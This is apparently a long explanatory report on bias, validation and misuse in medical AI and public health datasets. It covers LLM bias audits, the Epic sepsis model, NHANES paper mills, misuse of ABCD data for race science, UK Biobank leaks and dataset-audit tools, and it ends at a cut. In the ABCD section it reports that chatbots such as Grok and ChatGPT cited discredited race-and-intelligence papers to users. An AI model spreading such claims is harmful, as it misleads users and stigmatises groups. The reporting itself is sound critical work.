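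Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain, which US doctors have long undertreated in Black and Hispanic patients. They described patients of four races and both sexes, sometimes stating race and sex and sometimes giving only a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. The average differences in rated pain were all smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and a first experiment with six cases could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Most of the models were also small or fairly old. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

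Random changes in answers make tests of open-weight medical models harder to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and found that 20.3% of answers changed across six models. The rate was lowest for MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, at 16.0%, and highest for OpenBioLLM 8B, another medical model. But Young and Matthews cite noise floors, or rates of random change, of 2.5% to 23.7% in a different set of clinical tasks, so chance could explain much of the 20.3%. The added text also sometimes made no sense, because the program described a 45-year-old whenever a question didn't begin with the patient's age, even if the question was about a newborn or statistics.

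Social circumstances seem to affect the models' answers more than race does. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), one model changed its triage decision in 26% of cases when the researchers added a history of substance use, and in 13% when they added that the patient had no such history. Adding the patient's race changed 3% to 5% of another model's decisions, and "White" had slightly more effect than "Black" or "Hispanic". Young and Matthews also describe a study that judged triage changes against patient outcomes. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not.

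Other recent tests found little evidence of racial bias in triage, though they could have missed moderate effects. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which also covered hiring and lending, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that take actions, four of 34 results were significant after correction, and in all four, names typical of White men scored lowest. A clinician who reviewed the AgentFairBench triage cases objected that the test treated triage as a yes-or-no decision rather than a way to rank patients by urgency.

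These results are compatible with the large studies by Omar and colleagues, which had enough answers to detect differences of one or two percentage points. Differences that small could affect many people if hospitals used a model widely. But all these tests measured models' answers, not patients' care, and a doctor might ignore a poor recommendation or never ask for one. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that Omar and colleagues planned to test models in hospitals next.

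### Knee pain and patients' own reports

AI can also reveal a need that doctors have overlooked. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than White patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading system, which dates from the 1950s, may miss some of the damage.

In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested these explanations with data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study that shares its X-rays and pain scores with outside researchers. They trained a model to predict each patient's reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade. Differences in knee severity accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain when measured by the radiologists' grades, and 43% when measured by the model's scores. The results were similar for patients with lower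 incomes and less education. Because the model used only the X-rays, much of the unexplained pain probably came from visible features of the knee that the standard grades did not capture.

The choice of label made this possible. A model trained to copy radiologists' grades would have missed the same things they did, just as the commercial algorithm reproduced unequal spending. The diversity of the patients also mattered, because models trained on less diverse groups explained less of the gap.

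Doctors use the severity of arthritis to help decide who should have a knee replacement, so a better measure could give more Black patients access to surgery. But Pierson and colleagues worked with existing records and did not test whether surgeons would change their decisions. More than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained. Patients' reports of pain are affected by mood, expectations and the wording of the question, but they are still closer to what treatment is meant to relieve than a grade that leaves out part of the damage.

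## Misuse of open health data and of the models trained on it

People can misuse health data, or a model trained on it, carelessly or on purpose. A researcher may accidentally publish patients' records along with computer code, or someone may lie to get the records. A hospital may forget to ask whether developers tested a model on patients like its own, or it may use a model that it knows is for research only. Warnings and automatic checks can prevent many accidents, but a person who intends to break the rules will look for a way around these safeguards.

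### Using a model beyond its tested purpose

A model's test results hold only for patients and tasks like those in the test. In an earlier example, 200 of 1,000 patients were ill, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% flagged a group of patients of whom two-thirds were ill. Suppose a clinic uses that model to screen 1,000 people without symptoms, 10 of whom are ill. With the same error rates, it would flag 8 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so only 7% of the people flagged would be ill. Sensitivity would probably fall too, because disease without symptoms is often at an early stage and harder to detect.

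Rocher and Morley write in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that health services often use risk-prediction tools far from the setting where developers built them, which leads to poor performance and sometimes to measurable harm. A well-known example is the commercial model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the model missed 67% of 2,552 patients with sepsis. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own records first.

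Epic at least knew which hospitals had its model, but someone who trains a model on open data can put it online as a free calculator and never learn who uses it. A few models built on Kaggle tables of unknown origin seem to have reached clinics. Dataset terms do little to prevent such use. PadChest's agreement forbids users from relying on the data for patient care, but a doctor who uses a model someone else trained on it has never signed that agreement.

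In 2025, Google released MedGemma, an open medical model trained partly on MIMIC-CXR and on PAD-UFES-20, a dataset of Brazilian skin images. In the model's documentation, Google tells developers to adapt and validate it for their own purpose, and warns that its outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment.

In January 2026 Google publicised two uses of MedGemma that differ in how close they come to those limits. Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration used it to extract information from more than 30,000 pathology reports for a study of lung cancer surgery. An extraction error would slightly distort a statistic. In Malaysia, Qmed Asia adapted MedGemma into a chat tool that helps doctors find advice in national guidelines. A doctor might act on a wrong answer straight away, so whether this use is acceptable depends on how well Qmed Asia tested the adapted version.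 Neither use is a documented misuse, but anyone can download MedGemma and run it privately, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### Mass-produced papers from a national survey

Researchers can also misuse data without breaking any access rule. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews, examines and tests about 10,000 people every two-year cycle. Anyone in any country can download the results instantly, as *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out. The latest survey has more than 700 variables, and free software can download them ready for analysis.

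Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 NHANES papers from January 2014 to October 2024 that linked a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. There were about four a year until 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counted NHANES papers that examined the same factor and condition as another NHANES paper. Three of these factor-condition pairings had six papers each.

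| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers linking one factor to one condition | 33 | 190 (to 9 October) |
| Papers with the same factor and condition as another paper | 12 | 198 |
| All papers using NHANES | 2,535 | 5,182 |

Repeating a study is useful when the second team collects new data. These teams analysed the same survey, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Studying one factor at a time is a poor way to investigate a condition with many causes, such as depression. People who eat badly may also sleep less, exercise less and earn less, so each of these factors can appear linked to depression even if only one contributes to it. The papers usually adjusted for a few characteristics such as age, sex and smoking, but not for the other factors NHANES measures.

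Testing many factors also produces false findings. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and about 5% of factors with no real link will meet that standard by chance. A program that tested 700 variables unrelated to depression would therefore find about 35 significant links to it. If each link were published in a separate paper, each paper might look sound because its readers would see only one test.

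Suchak and colleagues illustrated the problem with 28 papers on depression, none of which had corrected for the tests in the others. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks m results from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the result in place k with a stricter limit:

p ≤ (k/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

Every result up to the last one that meets its limit stays significant. With 28 results, the sum in brackets is 3.93. The results ranked 14th and 15th both had a p-value of 0.008, above the limit of 0.0068 for 15th place, and no later result met its limit, so 13 results stayed significant.

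This number depends heavily on the method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the sum in brackets and would keep all 28 results, because even the largest p-value was only 0.044. But both calculations assume that researchers ran only the 28 published tests. If they had run 100 tests and published only the 28 with significant results, the milder correction would also keep only 13. Nobody knows how many tests they ran, so the study cannot show how many of the 28 findings are false.

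Choosing which years to analyse gives researchers more chances to find a statistically significant result. NHANES recruits new people for every survey, so each survey is a separate test. For a factor with no link to a disease, the chance that at least one of ten surveys gives a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation and reported that ten used only some of the available years, although their own table shows 11. Two of the papers concerned diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999 to 2020. The pandemic interrupted the next survey, which could be an innocent reason for stopping in 2018, but it does not explain the different starting years.

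Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts, combine automatic data analysis with AI writing tools. The evidence is mostly the papers' timing and similarity. The researchers did not test the papers for AI-written text and did not accuse any of them of coming from a mill. Much of the growth in 2022 came before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November, so AI chatbots cannot have caused all of it. Ready-made software and pressure to publish probably contributed. Between 2021 and 2024, 292 of 316 papers had a main author based in China, compared with 2 of 25 before 2021. The researchers suggest that career incentives there, or a few very productive groups, may be responsible.

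The same pattern appears in other datasets. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) found signs of exploitation by paper mills in nine of the 36 they studied in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*. They forecast the number of papers using trends from before 2023, according to GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026). The nine datasets had 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Some of the extra papers may be good, because AI tools also help honest researchers work faster.

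Spick and colleagues blame permissive access, but their nine datasets include UK Biobank, which approves each project, and MIMIC, which requires credentials. Vetting confirms who researchers are and what they say they will study, but it does not stop them from writing any number of poor papers once approved.

Journals have responded by making such papers harder to publish. Byrne and Stender (2025) write in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals. By October 2025, two large publishers, named in Enssib's *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* as PLOS and Frontiers, had tightened their policies. According to NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, they automatically reject the vast majority of papers based on public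 health datasets. Rumi Chunara, an NYU researcher who sometimes uses such data, called the policies reasonable.

Nature reported in 2025 that the *Journal of Global Health* instead requires authors to disclose how many papers on open datasets they have published in the past three years, whether they used AI to prepare the manuscript and how they ruled out false positives. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* also raises the problem of papers that repackage results others have already published.

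Automatic rejection saves editors time, but it may stop careful work, including studies that use public data to look for bias. Disclosure rules are better targeted, though they depend on researchers answering honestly. According to Spick and colleagues, publishers were still discouraging papers based on open health data in February 2026.

### Claims about race and intelligence

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 US children for about ten years with brain scans, clinical tests and DNA samples. NIH holds the data under controlled access. Applicants need a suitable academic post and their institution's authorisation, and must describe their planned research. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how a group that writes about race and intelligence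 got around these rules.

Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied in 2018 for data from a study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. He told NIH that he was researching differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. Emails that emerged in a later lawsuit show that a collaborator had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race. In 2019, Pesta and his collaborators published a paper claiming that genes probably explained why mixed-race people with more European ancestry scored higher on intelligence tests.

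NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data a month later. About a year after that, while still investigating him, it approved his application for the ABCD data. NIH suspended his access to its repositories in 2021. By January 2026 the group had produced at least 16 papers from the children's data. Pesta denies misleading NIH and defends the research. He told university investigators that he had destroyed the data, but could not say for certain whether a collaborator had made a copy.

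The main flaw in these papers is confounding, which occurs when something else affects the outcome and is also linked to the supposed cause. Suppose genes have no effect on group differences, and children in well-off homes score 105 on average and children in poor homes 95, whatever their ancestry. If 70% of children with more European ancestry live in well-off homes, compared with 40% of the others, their average scores will be 102 and 99. Living conditions would account for the entire three-point gap between the ancestry groups.

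The 2019 paper's only measure of social and economic circumstances was the parents' education. Adjusting for education would remove only part of such a gap, because families with the same education can differ in income, wealth, neighbourhood and how much discrimination they face.

Genes can contribute to differences within a group without explaining the difference between groups. In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with seeds from the same bag planted in two plots, one with rich soil and one with poor soil. All the plants in a plot share the same soil, so differences in height within the plot come from genes. The difference in average height between the plots comes from the soil.

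Some writers compare groups' average polygenic scores instead, but the scores are not comparable across ancestries. They lose accuracy outside the population that supplied the data, as earlier sections explained, and small errors can add up to a false difference between averages. The difference between groups A and B is

2 × Σ β(p_A − p_B)

where β is a variant's estimated effect and p its frequency in each group. If living conditions differ along with ancestry in the original study, some of their effect can end up in β. Suppose a score has 1,000 variants whose frequencies differ by 0.1, and each β is wrong by 0.002 standard deviations in the direction that favours group A. The errors alone create a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points.

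Predictions of height can be checked because people can measure height directly. In 2017, Alicia Martin and colleagues applied a genetic height score based on European data to the open 1000 Genomes data. The score predicted that the African populations would be considerably shorter than Europeans, contrary to measurements. A similar error in a score for intelligence would be harder to notice.

Some of the group's comparisons also used very few children. A 2023 paper that ranked ethnic groups by IQ included one group of only 17 children. With the usual spread of IQ scores, the average of 17 children could be seven points too high or too low.

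Social media posts that drew on the papers still had millions of views, and McIntire reports that ChatGPT and Grok cited some of the papers when users asked about race and intelligence. On the social network X, Grok referred users to the research more than two dozen times in the first weeks of January 2026. This is probably because chatbots retrieve sources that closely match a question, and few mainstream geneticists publish rankings of ethnic groups by IQ. A user who sees the name of a respected NIH study in the answer may not realise that the study's scientists reject the claim.

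In the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, its leaders say that the applicant gave misleading information and broke the terms of his agreement, and that NIH revoked his access. They add that nobody released names or other identifying details, and that respected journals did not publish the papers. They had not told families earlier because they feared causing distress and drawing attention to the claims. Several families told McIntire that they would never have taken part if they had known the data could be used this way. The letter calls NIH's response swift but omits that NIH approved the application while it was investigating the same researcher.

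Such cases seem rare, but their true number is unknown. NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests for data since 2007, and McIntire found 63 known incidents in which NIH wrongly released genetic data, researchers used the data for unapproved purposes, or the data became vulnerable to theft. US government auditors warned in 2025 that NIH lacked the resources to monitor downloads properly and might be missing violations. In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, the bioethicist Sabrina Derrington argues that the system relies too much on good faith. Removing names could not have prevented the harm these papers caused, because they made claims about whole groups and did not need to identify any child.

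### UK Biobank records on GitHub

Researchers have repeatedly published UK Biobank participants' records by accident. Journals often require them to share their analysis code, and some uploaded data to GitHub along with it. According to Rocher and Morley, UK Biobank has sent at least 80 legal notices to have such files taken down. One file contained millions of diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. Others can copy these files before anyone removes them.

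The records had no names, but a few ordinary facts can identify someone. UK Biobank's half a million volunteers were born across about 400 different months, so roughly 1,250 share each month of birth, and about 625 of those are the same sex. If each of the 625 had three hospital stays over 5,000 days, an average of 625 × 3/5,000, or about 0.4, would be admitted on any given day. A relative or colleague might know a participant's sex, month of birth, and the date of one admission and the reason for it. The first three facts would match a single record about two times in three, and the reason would usually identify the right record in the remaining cases.

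*The Guardian* tested the risk of re-identification in March 2026 and correctly identified one volunteer's UK Biobank record from two easily known facts. Because the volunteer had agreed to help, the test shows that an acquaintance could find a particular person, but not that a stranger could identify everyone in the dataset. UK Biobank replied that it had no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly in 14 years. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who looked up a neighbour's diagnosis would have little reason to report it.

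### Listings on Alibaba

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to UK Biobank's report on the incident (UK Biobank (2026)), its staff checked more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or summary results that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records. One of the three described health records for all 500,000 volunteers.

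The researchers in charge of two projects traced the leaks to people who were not registered to use the data. A postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital had used a colleague's login, and a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had used a registered researcher's account. The source of the third listing is still unclear because a screenshot matched one hospital's project while the dataset matched another's.

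UK Biobank's cloud platform had blocked downloads of its original files since August 2024, but researchers could still download their results. The platform did not automatically check those results for participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people involved modified the data and exported it as though it were their own analysis.

The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the vendor did not believe anyone had bought the data (Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). UK Biobank's chief executive wrote that "we were advised that no sales had been made" (Collins, in *A message to our participants*). In a later report, UK Biobank also said it believes there were no sales, but acknowledged that it had relied heavily on other people's accounts and could verify little independently.

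Even if no one bought the data, sellers shared some of it. A company working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of participants' records from one seller, and a hospital researcher reviewed a dataset after contacting another. Sellers can't send data directly through Xianyu, so they had to deliver it through other channels. If a buyer also paid outside Xianyu, the marketplace might have no record of the sale.

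According to Hallam (2026), in *UK*, Murray also told MPs that UK Biobank could not "assure 100%" that nobody was identifiable, and that the data might include sex, month and year of birth, and attendance dates. The calculation above uses the same kinds of facts.

The ABCD and UK Biobank data were both under controlled access, so neither case shows what happens when anyone can download a dataset. Approval did not stop an applicant from misdescribing his plans or a student from borrowing a password. But it later let UK Biobank match screenshots to particular projects and ban the institutions involved, which would be impossible with a dataset that anyone can download anonymously.

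Data that has already been downloaded is harder to control. About 1,500 institutions could download UK Biobank data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had not confirmed that they had deleted it when they were supposed to. Closing the platform also hurt honest researchers. Their running analyses stopped, and they reported missed or threatened thesis deadlines. The platform was still reopening in stages in December 2026, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*.

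Models trained on health data could also leak it. UK Biobank warns that someone might be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. It does not report that this has happened with its data, but it plans to commission research on the risk of identification, including from newer AI models.

### Insurers and other companies

In 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given insurance companies access to its data despite earlier assurances. UK Biobank's chief executive said it was "factually wrong" to suggest that the organisation had not been open with participants (Progress Educational Trust, *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*). A government minister said that the assurances covered identifiable data, and that volunteers had been told industry researchers could apply for the rest (Camrose, 2023, in *UK Biobank*).

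UK Biobank says in its *Participant newsletter 2024/25* that it used to treat insurers like other applicants but stopped approving them in January 2025. None of these accounts documents an insurer using the data to set premiums, but an insurer could do so without identifying participants. It could learn from the data which characteristics predict illness, then charge more to customers with those characteristics.

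A more recent commercial case is unresolved. In April 2026, another anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using UK Biobank records without permission. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not link the informant's sample dataset to any project.

### Effects on who takes part

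Misuse can make future datasets less representative if it discourages some groups more than others from sharing their data. Rocher and Morley point out that people from minority ethnic groups are already among the least willing to share health data for research and are the most likely to be harmed by poorly targeted AI models.

By 22 May 2026, only 158 UK Biobank participants had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw because of the Alibaba listings, or about 1 in 2,700 of those the project could contact. The wider public may react more strongly than UK Biobank's volunteers, who have supported the project for more than 15 years. When the government planned to collect family doctors' records across England in 2021, the number of people opting out almost doubled in one month.

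## Documenting and auditing datasets before models are trained

Good documentation lets developers decide whether a dataset suits their purpose before they spend months on a model. Automated audits also depend on it, because a program can check whether the type of scanner predicts the diagnosis only if the dataset records which scanner was used. But documentation can't supply missing results when doctors tested too few patients from one group, or correct labels that software got wrong.

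### From datasheets to STANDING Together

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that machine learning datasets come with datasheets, like those that list an electronic component's properties and safe operating limits. The final 2021 version has 56 questions, including why people created the dataset and who paid for it (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*). In 2022, a Google Research team adapted the datasheet for health data. Their Healthsheet has 83 questions, including some about the criteria for including patients and the languages staff used with them.

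STANDING Together, an international project that ran from 2021 to 2023, produced 29 recommendations on what creators of a dataset should document and what its users should do. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The team reviewed existing guidance, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items. They then used a Delphi process, in which people vote and comment separately over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording in between. The first round had 194 voters and the second had 106. In the third, 71 people voted on one late addition. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, England, to amend the items and vote again. They considered 32 and dropped three.

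More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, but the country count includes people who only looked at the drafts online. Voters in the Delphi study came from 25 countries. In the online votes, the organisers would drop an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold. At the Birmingham meeting, an item needed 70% of votes in favour to stay. The 26 people there therefore made all the cuts, although comments from earlier rounds had shaped the wording.

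Eighteen of the recommendations are for dataset creators, who should provide a plain-language summary, state the dataset's version, licence and purpose, and explain where the data came from, how they selected records and what changed over time. They should also describe which groups are present or missing, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and any known bias from missing values, measuring devices or labels. The remaining items cover ethics approval, patient involvement and earlier assessments of bias.

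A short record for an imaginary chest X-ray dataset might look like this.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | 48,000 frontal X-rays of 21,000 adults from two public hospitals in one city, 2015–2022 |
| Purpose | Research on detecting pneumonia. Unsuitable for children or for estimating how common pneumonia is |
| Funding and interests | A public grant. One creator owns shares in a company that sells X-ray software |
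| Consent | The ethics board waived consent, and nobody informed patients individually |
| Selection | All adults X-rayed in the emergency departments. No outpatients |
| Changes over time | Hospital B replaced its scanners in March 2019. COVID-19 cases appear from 2020 |
| Ethnicity, as patients reported it | White 61%, Black 12%, Asian 8%, other 4%, unknown 15% |
| Missing data | Ethnicity is unknown for 6% of patients at hospital A and 27% at hospital B, where staff often don't ask people who arrive by ambulance |
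| Labels | Software extracted them from reports. Two radiologists checked 400 images labelled "pneumonia" and rejected 76 of the labels |
| Known limitations | Nearly all portable X-rays, which staff use for the sickest patients, come from hospital B |
| Version | 1.2, which corrects 310 labels |

A team building a tool for adult emergency patients in the same city could start with these data, while a children's clinic could rule them out at once. Anyone comparing a model's errors between ethnic groups can see that the results for hospital B will be less reliable. Developers can also see from the entry on portable X-rays that a model might learn a shortcut. But the radiologists judged 19% of the pneumonia labels they checked to be wrong, and a developer still has to decide whether to relabel the images or find another dataset.

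Privacy limits what dataset creators can include. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only totals for each group when details about individuals could identify or endanger them. In some countries, for example, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment. But totals are much less useful for testing a model. If users know that 12% of patients are Black but not which ones, they can't calculate the model's sensitivity for Black patients.

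The other 11 recommendations are for people who use the data. Before testing a model, they should name the groups it might harm, then report its performance in each group with the statistical uncertainty. They should also look for problems in groups they had not named. They should disclose and justify any use of race or sex as an input, or of a proxy label such as health spending. They should also disclose separate decision thresholds for different groups and any other method meant to change the model's performance across groups. Finally, they should explain how the dataset's limitations affect the intended use and how they will monitor the risks.

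The recommendations set no minimum number of patients for any group and no fixed list of groups. This makes sense for guidance meant for every country, since caste, for example, affects health only in some places. But regulators told the project that they struggled to decide what counts as acceptable practice, and the recommendations leave much of that decision to them.

### What creators record and what they leave out

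Dataset creators usually describe their equipment better than the flaws in their data. In *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (2024), Galanty, Luitse and colleagues built a 45-item questionnaire called BEAMRAD, based partly on datasheets, and applied it to 37 public datasets released between 2019 and mid-2023. Fifteen contained MRI scans, five photographs of the back of the eye, and 17 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

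| Information | Share of datasets that gave it |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from | 92% |
| Devices used | 86% |
| Patient characteristics, such as age and sex | 59% |
| When the data were collected | 46% |
| Instructions for the people who labelled the data | 26% of those with labels |
| The dataset's limitations | 19% |
| Missing values | 14% |

Scanners often store their model and settings with each image, so this information takes little effort to supply. Measuring label errors takes more work, and admitting them may put users off. Galanty and colleagues report that 26 datasets came with an explanation of how their creators chose patients, but the paper's percentages for the three types of data imply a total of about 18, which makes these figures hard to interpret.

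Few creators of health datasets use the standard formats. Heinke and colleagues searched GitHub and papers that cited the formats for documents in five formats, including the datasheet and the Healthsheet. Of the 260 documents they found, 18 described health data, including 11 datasheets and 2 Healthsheets. The main searches date from 2024 and would have missed private documents. Journal articles and other documents can also describe a dataset thoroughly, so the BEAMRAD results are better evidence about what information is missing.

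None of the five formats covers everything STANDING Together recommends documenting. Heinke and colleagues broke these recommendations into 51 pieces of information. The Healthsheet covers 29 of them, more than any other format. Thirteen appear in none of the five, including creators' competing interests and bias that might arise from labelling. The formats also differ greatly, with more than half of the 138 pieces of information they cover appearing in only one format.

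The TRAM-AI checklist, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026, addresses a more basic problem, whether developers can use the files at all. Yesil Science's *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (2026) describes its 14 items, which 33 experts agreed on. When researchers tried the checklist on ten public datasets, nine met the item on matching files to patients, three marked the training and test files in a standard way, and one offered an automated check for damaged files.

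"Often unusable" overstates these results. A developer who can match files to patients can split them so that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Without a standard split, though, two teams may test their models on different patients and be unable to compare their results. Ten datasets are also too few to estimate how common any of these problems is.

### Few studies report results by group

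Demographic information is often missing from the datasets that researchers use most. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) cites an earlier study by Paul Yi and colleagues, which found that only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity. But researchers who have the information may not use it. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products.

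| | Studies |
|---|---|
| All studies | 545 |
| Gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race | 392 |
| Also gave the product's performance for those groups | 77 |
| Gave the number of patients by race or ethnicity | 45 |
| Also gave performance by race or ethnicity | 8 |

Osaka Metropolitan University's September 2026 news release about the review, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, could give the impression that all 545 studies had demographic data. The review covers tests of finished products, so it doesn't measure how well public datasets are documented. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* also found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity in the documents for products approved in Japan.

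Walston and colleagues found no clear sign that studies were becoming more likely to report performance by group. The odds of doing so rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the 95% interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, so the improvement may still have been substantial.

They also calculated how badly a product could perform in a group without this being visible in its overall result. The lowest possible sensitivity in the group is

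1 − (1 − S)/x

where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients who have the disease. If S is 84% and women are 47% of those patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. This would happen only if the product detected the disease in every man who had it. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, sensitivity could be zero.

Many studies are too small to settle the question on their own. A tuberculosis study needs about 139 infected patients of each sex to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. By this kind of calculation, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were too small. Small studies should still publish their counts for each group so that other researchers can combine them.

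### How G-AUDIT examines a dataset

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built G-AUDIT, a tool that searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images, to text and tables.

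G-AUDIT needs the data, the labels and the recorded attributes of each item, such as the patient's age or the clinic. It scores every attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can predict the attribute from the data. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. For example, a clinic's name might predict cancer, but a model given only the photograph can't use it unless the photograph shows which clinic it came from.

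The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic, which use different cameras. Suppose each supplies 500 photographs, and 40% of those from the cancer clinic and 10% of those from the general clinic show cancer. Utility is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

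MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Overall, 25% of the photographs show cancer, which gives an uncertainty of 0.811 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). Knowing the clinic reduces the average uncertainty to 0.720 bits, so the mutual information is 0.091 bits. G-AUDIT then rescales this value so that 0 means no more connection than chance would produce and 1 means a perfect match.

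To measure detectability, the program divides the photographs into several parts. It trains a model to predict a photograph's clinic, using all but one part, then applies the model to the part left out. It repeats this until every photograph has a prediction. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true clinics.

A model that recognises cancer could guess the clinic better than chance even if the cameras were identical. To prevent this, G-AUDIT trains one model on only the cancer photographs and another on only the harmless ones, so the diagnosis can't help identify the clinic. The program skips this step when the label is a consequence of what the data describe, as when test results predict death, because separating patients by outcome could then create false connections. Among patients who died, for example, those without injuries are more likely to have had a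 serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the whole population.

Drenkow and colleagues tried the tool on skin images from ISIC's 2019 collection, with labels reduced to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
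| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three most suspicious attributes describe the image rather than the patient. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a model could recover the original height, probably because it recognised the camera or clinic. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed this.

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so the researchers estimated how much damage such a shortcut could do. They added an artificial mark to the training images, varied how strongly it was linked to the label, and trained a model. In the test images they reversed the link, so that the mark appeared only on images with the opposite label. When the mark's utility matched what they had measured for the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to the worst case, since at a new clinic the link between camera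 and cancer would more likely disappear than reverse.

In the second test, models had to check short extracts from Johns Hopkins medical notes for language that stigmatises patients. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat racial groups or the sexes differently.

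In the third test, on predicting death in intensive care from MIMIC-III data, many of the most detectable attributes indicated missing measurements. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it may be a legitimate sign of severe illness. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a useful medical sign from an accident of data collection, so someone who knows the field has to judge each result.

Skin colour had a utility of zero, meaning that it gave no information about the diagnosis in these images. A model could still perform worse on dark skin if the data contain too few examples to learn from. Rare shortcuts can also get low scores. If 1% of images contained a mark that appeared only with cancer, and 25% of all images showed cancer, the mutual information would be only 0.02 bits, less than a quarter of the figure for the two clinics. G-AUDIT takes the labels as given, so it can't show whether a group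 has fewer recorded cases because it is healthier or because doctors tested it less.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

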